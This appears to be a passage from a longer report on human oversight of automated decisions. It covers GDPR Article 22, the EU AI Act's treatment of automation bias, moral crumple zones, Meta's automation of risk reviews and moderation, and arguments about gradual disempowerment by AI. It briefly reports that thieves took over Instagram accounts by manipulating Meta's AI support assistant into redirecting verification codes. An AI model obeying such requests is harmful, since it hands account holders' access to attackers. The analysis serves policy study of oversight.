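Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refusal of a loan is a typical example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

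Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Guidance from European data protection authorities in 2018 said that human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. Otherwise, a bank could avoid the rule by hiring someone to click "confirm".

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer fully for the decision, because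 the lender often doesn't know how the score was calculated.

The ruling's test is how much the output influences the decision, which is more realistic than asking whether a person was present. But a lender may refuse 97% of applicants with low scores either because its staff copy the score or because they checked each application and the score was nearly always right. A score provider may also have no way of knowing how each customer uses the score.

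Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without a person if they tell those affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

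This weakens protection for people who would never think of contesting a decision. One advantage is that an organisation that may lawfully automate a decision has less reason to employ someone to pretend to make it, and could spend the money on hearing complaints properly.

California's 2026 law against firing workers by AI alone raises the same problem as the word "solely". A manager who dismisses everyone on a list that software produced has taken part in the decision without necessarily making it. Still, a human decision may be worth more here than in Cigna's system, because a manager often has information that the software lacks. If a warehouse worker's output dropped for a month, her manager may know that she was training two new colleagues.

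### A legal duty to be aware of automation bias

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. For systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

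Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act is apparently the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and that automation bias is the only one it names. People who oversee AI may also have other biases, including algorithm aversion. The drafting history doesn't explain the choice. The European Parliament had warned in an opinion that people who rely on AI miss chances to practise their skills, but the final text leaves this out.

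Their main criticism is that the Act puts the duty on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead, or at least as well. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias occurs at the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The deployer has to assign competent overseers, but it also sets their caseload and decides whether they get into trouble for disagreeing with the system. A hospital could buy software with excellent warnings and then give its staff ten seconds a case.

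The duty is also hard to enforce. Proving that automation bias affected a particular decision requires showing what the person would have decided without the AI, and often what the right answer was. For many decisions, such as whether an applicant deserved a job, Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone can establish this. Planted cases like those suggested for insurers would be more practical, because the right answers are known.

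Even perfect compliance with the Act might achieve little, because it calls for awareness of automation bias, and people can be aware of a bias and still have it. Reminders and training did little to reduce it in Skitka's experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards that will detail the Act's requirements should refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias instead of awareness of it.

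### What effective oversight would take

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" when a person actively takes part and improves decisions, and "effective" when this has a tangible effect, such as preventing harm. To intervene, a person needs enough time, an interface that allows it, and some information about how reliable the system's answer is likely to be and why the system produced it.

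The person also needs authority. When schools in England closed during the pandemic in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Formal authority may not be enough either. People may hesitate to override a system if they fear the consequences of overriding it when it was right. The discipline alleged in the UnitedHealth case would have that effect.

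Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and set up its safeguards accordingly. This would be a good default for insurers too, because the company, which has the logs, would have to show that its doctors change outcomes.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

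*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all these approaches depend on people judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and correcting it when it is wrong, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

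Second, he argues that such policies can do harm. A government that wants to use a flawed algorithm can answer every objection by saying that a person makes the final decision. The human reviewer then makes the system more acceptable without making it safer, and officials and vendors can blame the reviewer for its mistakes. On this view, requiring a human signature could be worse than requiring nothing, because without the requirement the government would have to defend the algorithm itself.

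Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. For PxDx, the first step would require Cigna to test whether doctors who see only the codes catch wrongful denials. If they don't, the company would have to show them more information or stop claiming that their review protects patients.

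The evidence in earlier sections supports much of this, though it is less uniform than Green's argument requires. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists working with an AI found more cancers and often overruled it. They were experienced, saw the images themselves and had been told how to use the AI's scores. So people can sometimes do what a policy requires, and the most useful part of Green's proposal is the requirement to test this beforehand. Democratic approval suits a welfare office better than a private company, where a regulator would probably have to stand in for the public. A slow approval process also allows more mistakes if the algorithm would have made fewer than the officials it replaced.

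### What people offer besides accuracy

One reason to keep a human decision-maker, largely separate from catching errors, is that people who lose a benefit or a job may want to put their case to someone who can change the result. Cigna says that its medical directors can and would reverse the denial of a test on appeal if they received evidence that it was necessary. This is a safeguard, but it leaves the patient to notice the mistake, gather the evidence and appeal.

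Hearing appeals can be a better use of money than having someone sign off on every decision, if enough people appeal. In the earlier example, an organisation paid $200,000 a year to have someone review all 100,000 of an AI's decisions. If a proper hearing took an hour and cost $60, the same money would pay for about 3,300 hearings. But if only 0.2% of people appealed, there would be 200 hearings, which could correct at most 4% of the AI's 5,000 errors. An organisation that relies on appeals therefore has to make appealing easy, and should also review some decisions that nobody appealed.

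Explanation is a weaker reason for requiring a person than it first appears. An AI can produce an explanation, and a doctor who never opened the file has no reasons to give. A person who did consider the case can at least be questioned about it. Notices alone don't achieve this. One Cigna plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, says that a 2016 letter named PxDx but that he learned what had happened only from the ProPublica article in 2023. (Cigna denies sending him that letter.)

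People can also show mercy. Suppose a benefits office uses an automated system that stops payments to anyone who misses two appointments, and a father misses both because his daughter is in intensive care. The system has applied the rule correctly, so its decision would not count as an error on any measure of accuracy. An official can see that the rule was meant for people who don't bother to turn up, and make an exception. An AI could be allowed to make exceptions too, but somebody would have to trust it to do so. Officials, however, may be more merciful to people who resemble them.

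Finally, people often want someone to answer for a decision, and accountability can also improve the decision. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that participants made fewer errors when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But those participants could check the gauges. A doctor who is accountable for a decision has a reason to open the file, but that doesn't help if the employer's schedule leaves no time to read it.

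To provide any of these benefits, the person needs time, information and the power to change the result, so a signature alone is not enough. Some of the benefits don't require a person to decide every case. An organisation could let an AI make routine decisions and still give everyone affected a hearing with someone who has the authority to reverse the decision.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person who serves as a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it.

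One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had hardly practised. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those mistakes. She argues that this focus neglects how automation had shaped the pilots' skills and the situation they had to take over. Bainbridge had described the same problem in industrial plants 26 years before the crash.

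A person who has too little control can still be to blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected a task she agreed to do, but Uber had designed that task, which was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, and had assigned one person to it instead of two.

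A law that requires a doctor's signature can create a moral crumple zone, in which the doctor takes the blame for a system they have little control over. If an insurer's software recommends 3,000 denials a day and a doctor has an hour to sign them, that leaves 1.2 seconds for each. The insurer chose the software, the workload and the information on the screen, but the doctor's name is on every letter. The Cigna and UnitedHealth plaintiffs have avoided blaming the doctors by suing the companies. Utah's waiver shields the doctors named on AI prescription renewals from discipline, but protecting them does not by itself make anyone else responsible.

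Lawmakers could reduce the problem by making organisations liable for errors that nobody could have caught with the time and information the organisation gave its reviewers. Reviewers would be liable only for errors they had a fair chance to catch. An insurer, for example, would have to pay either for proper reviews or for the mistakes its doctors had no time to find.

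## Workers as a check on their own organisations

An insurer's doctors are supposed to protect patients even when that costs their employer money. Some employees elsewhere have a similar role. They review their employer's plans and can delay or stop them. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, such employees checked whether new features might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content.

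### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments of product updates, according to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). People had previously carried out almost all of these assessments, and a product team could not release an update to billions of users until the risk assessors approved it. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI. The decision lists risks and requirements, and the team itself confirms before launch that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

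Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in the sensitive areas of AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", which includes violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts could be true, since a small change to a feature for teenagers may carry little risk, but much then depends on who decides which changes are small.

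Low-risk decisions can also account for a large share of serious problems when there are many of them. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Suppose it conducts 30,000 and automates 90% of them. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of the automated cases hides a serious problem, as does one in 50 of the others (both rates are invented). There would be 27 serious problems in the automated group and 60 in the rest, so nearly a third would be in cases that Meta considers low-risk.

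Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. If a team doesn't think to mention a risk in a questionnaire, the AI may also have no information about it. Krieger still saw room for some automation, as did Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years and said that people can only do so much in a given time.

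Another former employee called the change almost "self-defeating", because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly found problems that the company should have taken more seriously. The remark is also a criticism of the old process, since human reviewers had presumably approved many of those launches.

### Job cuts and claims of better results

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) calls the number unspecified, while Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts it at more than 100, citing a Business Insider report. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* says the affected staff included programme managers for product risk. Protti told staff that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process and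 no longer needed as many roles. People Matters reports that he called the changes a "natural next step".

In March 2026 Protti described a system that fills in forms, compares proposals with laws and company policies, and looks for problems while programmers are still writing the code. Reading the code improves on relying on a questionnaire, because code can reveal a risk the team forgot to mention. He wrote that Meta wanted manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", but also that AI strengthens human judgement and does not replace it. He said that in most cases the AI does a first pass and experts double-check for accuracy.

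Protti doesn't say whether experts check every result before launch or only a sample, but the 2025 documents and the job cuts suggest that many launches go ahead without an expert's approval.

He also claims "dramatically better outcomes" without giving an error rate. Meta could test this claim by running the AI on old proposals that reviewers had blocked or changed, and on launches that later caused harm. It could then publish how many of the problems the AI caught.

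### The power to say no to an employer

Meta is also replacing people who moderate users' posts. In June 2026 AI handled half of the company's content review, and Meta aimed to raise this to 90% by the end of the year, according to Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta had said it would deploy the new systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods (Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot*).

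When Meta removes a risk reviewer, it saves a salary and also gets rid of someone who could block a feature it wants to launch. Replacing a moderator or a call-centre agent is different, because a moderator who removes a post is carrying out Meta's policy. Much of the harm from a bad launch falls on outsiders, who can't complain about a missing review they never knew about.

An AI system can also block a launch, and may do so more consistently than a reviewer under pressure from an impatient manager. But Meta's executives control what the system checks and how strict it is, so they can loosen it if it blocks too many launches. A human reviewer they overrule may argue, resign or speak to a journalist. NPR could report the plan only because it had obtained internal documents. Current and former employees also explained their concerns to NPR, some anonymously for fear of retaliation.

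Outside rules partly limit Meta's freedom. An agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, requires Meta to review products for privacy risks, according to current and former employees. This duty does not necessarily mean that a person has to conduct the reviews. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland also keeps control of decisions about products and data in the European Union.

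### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a much broader argument about what happens when organisations stop needing people. They think humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and governments without any AI trying to seize power. In outline, the argument is:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law voluntarily.
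2. Competition rewards organisations that replace people with AI once it is cheaper or better.
3. Each replacement can be reasonable on its own, so nobody has to intend the overall result.
4. Together, the replacements make institutions less dependent on people and weaken their reasons to serve them. Companies enriched by AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the process.

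In the worst case, Kulveit and colleagues write, people could no longer obtain even basic necessities, and humanity might die out.

They also claim that even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security services, and that those people can question or refuse orders. An AI that its owners successfully control would not challenge them out of personal conviction. It also wouldn't take bribes or build its own power base, so even a well-meaning government would have reasons to prefer it to human staff.

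### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

The evidence for this claim is mainly historical. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that links the growth of public education and political rights to states' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They also point to "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. They need less tax from their citizens and can use that income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

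Democratic institutions also matter, not just dependence on labour. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Once people have rights and working elections, these may survive even if their labour loses value. But no country has yet tested this with a population whose work is mostly unnecessary.

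*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, and argues that ordinary people already have little effective influence. They can vote, strike, rebel or stop doing the work, but AI would remove that last option. On this view, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but part of it depends on their work being needed.

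### How strongly competition pushes people out

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI more control. One advantage of AI is that companies don't have to pay minimum wage or social security contributions for it. The expectation that AI will soon take over the work could add to the pressure by giving people less reason to learn a skill and firms less reason to teach it.

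Executives disagree about how much AI will decide on its own. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, reports a Gartner survey in which 27% of chief executives and other business leaders expected AI to make decisions with minimal or no human involvement. About a third expected it to help people decide but not to decide independently. These are only expectations, and the "decisions" could range from ordering stationery to dismissing staff.

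A separate Gartner survey covered 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Among those whose companies had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported reducing their workforce. But companies with high returns from the technology had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as companies with low or negative returns. Companies that used AI to make their workers more productive gained the most.

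This supports only part of the claim about competition. Companies evidently cut jobs before they know whether AI pays, perhaps because they fear falling behind. But if the cuts bring no advantage, competitors that keep their staff should be able to survive. The answers are self-reported and describe an early period, so they can't show what will happen when AI is more capable.

Customers who prefer dealing with people may also slow replacement, especially when they can tell whether a person or an AI is serving them. A shopper who notices that a chatbot has answered may take her business elsewhere, but an Instagram user doesn't know whether a person or an AI assessed a new feature. Customers' preferences therefore do little to protect the employees whose job is to restrain the company.

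Liability could better protect reviewers' jobs. Catalini and colleagues describe keeping a human in the loop as unstable. In their account, people set the goals, machines do the work, and a shrinking, overstretched group of people takes responsibility for the results. Unless there are shared ways of checking AI and liability is priced properly, they expect a "Hollow Economy" with much measured activity but little human control. But liability will save a reviewer's job only if the reviewer prevents enough harm.

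### Refusing an order and exposing it

Replacing staff with AI weakens their ability to refuse work and their ability to expose wrongdoing in different ways. Refusal works only if the organisation can't easily replace the people who refuse. Once an AI can do their job, even a large group of employees who refuse may cause little delay. Exposure can work with only one person who knows what is happening and is willing to report it.

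Suppose an organisation needs *n* people to carry out a wrongful order, and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| People who carry out the order | Chance that someone exposes it |
|---|---|
| 50 | 64% |
| 49 | 63% |
| 25 | 40% |
| 5 | 10% |
| None | 0% |

Replacing the first person lowers the chance by less than one percentage point, which hardly seems to justify keeping an expensive employee. Replacing 45 people removes most of the protection, so replacements that are each reasonable can do harm together. The 2% is invented, however, and real employees do not act independently. If they all fear the same manager or believe the same excuse, 50 people may offer little more protection than one.

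Workers have often been a weak check. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that institutions run by people have revoked rights and taken part in genocide. They base their case for refusal on how institutions work, and they don't measure how often refusal succeeds.

An obedient AI system carries a risk even when its owner has good intentions. Social Media Today reported that thieves took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send verification codes to a different email address. Meta said it had fixed the fault. Human support agents fall for such tricks too, but the thieves would have had to deceive many of them, and any one of them might have become suspicious and warned the others.

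Developers train many AI systems to refuse some harmful requests. These refusals would restrain an organisation only if its managers couldn't remove them or switch to a more compliant system.

### Ownership, votes and law

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes, disputes that people in general would lose power. He argues that if AI does all the work, the income will go to the human owners of capital, and governments can tax it. People would also still choose what to buy, read and watch. He thinks leaders of governments and AI companies would see a threat to themselves coming, especially with truthful AI advisers, and are few enough to coordinate against it.

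All this assumes the AI is aligned, which roughly means that it does what the people it works for want. Davidson guesses that, with alignment solved, everyone being disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

But he concedes that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital, and that everyone else would depend on taxes and transfers. American workers receive about 60% of national income. If all of it went to the owners of AI instead and total income stayed the same, a 60% tax could give everyone else as much as they earn today. People would then depend on a government that no longer needed their work or their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

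If Davidson is right that the danger is a few people with too much power, employees who can refuse or expose those people's orders become more important as a check on them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The insurance laws in California and Arizona show that legislatures can still require a human decision. Kulveit and colleagues predict that voting will continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI for advice and for writing laws that few people understand. The claim that the loss of influence would become irreversible is also a forecast.

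Davidson also thinks that giving decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, and that refusing to do so could be "a grave mistake". The Swedish screening trial gives this some small-scale support, since radiologists using an AI found more cancers while doing far fewer readings. Davidson would leave much of the work on gradual problems until later, because they become visible as they develop. This is persuasive for mistakes that an organisation can reverse, but less so for the loss of skills and bargaining power, which people would need in order to respond.

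### Opposition, and AI as an overseer

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so the future will probably have more turning points than a steady decline would. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. His historical comparisons illustrate how this might happen, but don't show how likely it is.

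Some opposition has already worked. Commonwealth Bank withdrew 45 job cuts after the staff union took it to a tribunal, and Utah tightened its list of drugs after its medical board protested. But according to the union, the bank was offering overtime to get its calls answered. It probably still needed those workers, so its reversal is weak evidence of what staff could achieve once a company no longer needs them.

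AI could also strengthen oversight. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with fast-moving institutions. At a company like Meta, an AI could examine every change to the code, which human reviewers never had time to do, and it would have no career to protect. A regulator would benefit most from running its own AI, because the company couldn't make that system more lenient. The regulator would still need access to the company's records, and employees who could safely report what the records leave out, such as a conversation in which a manager told the team to ignore a warning.
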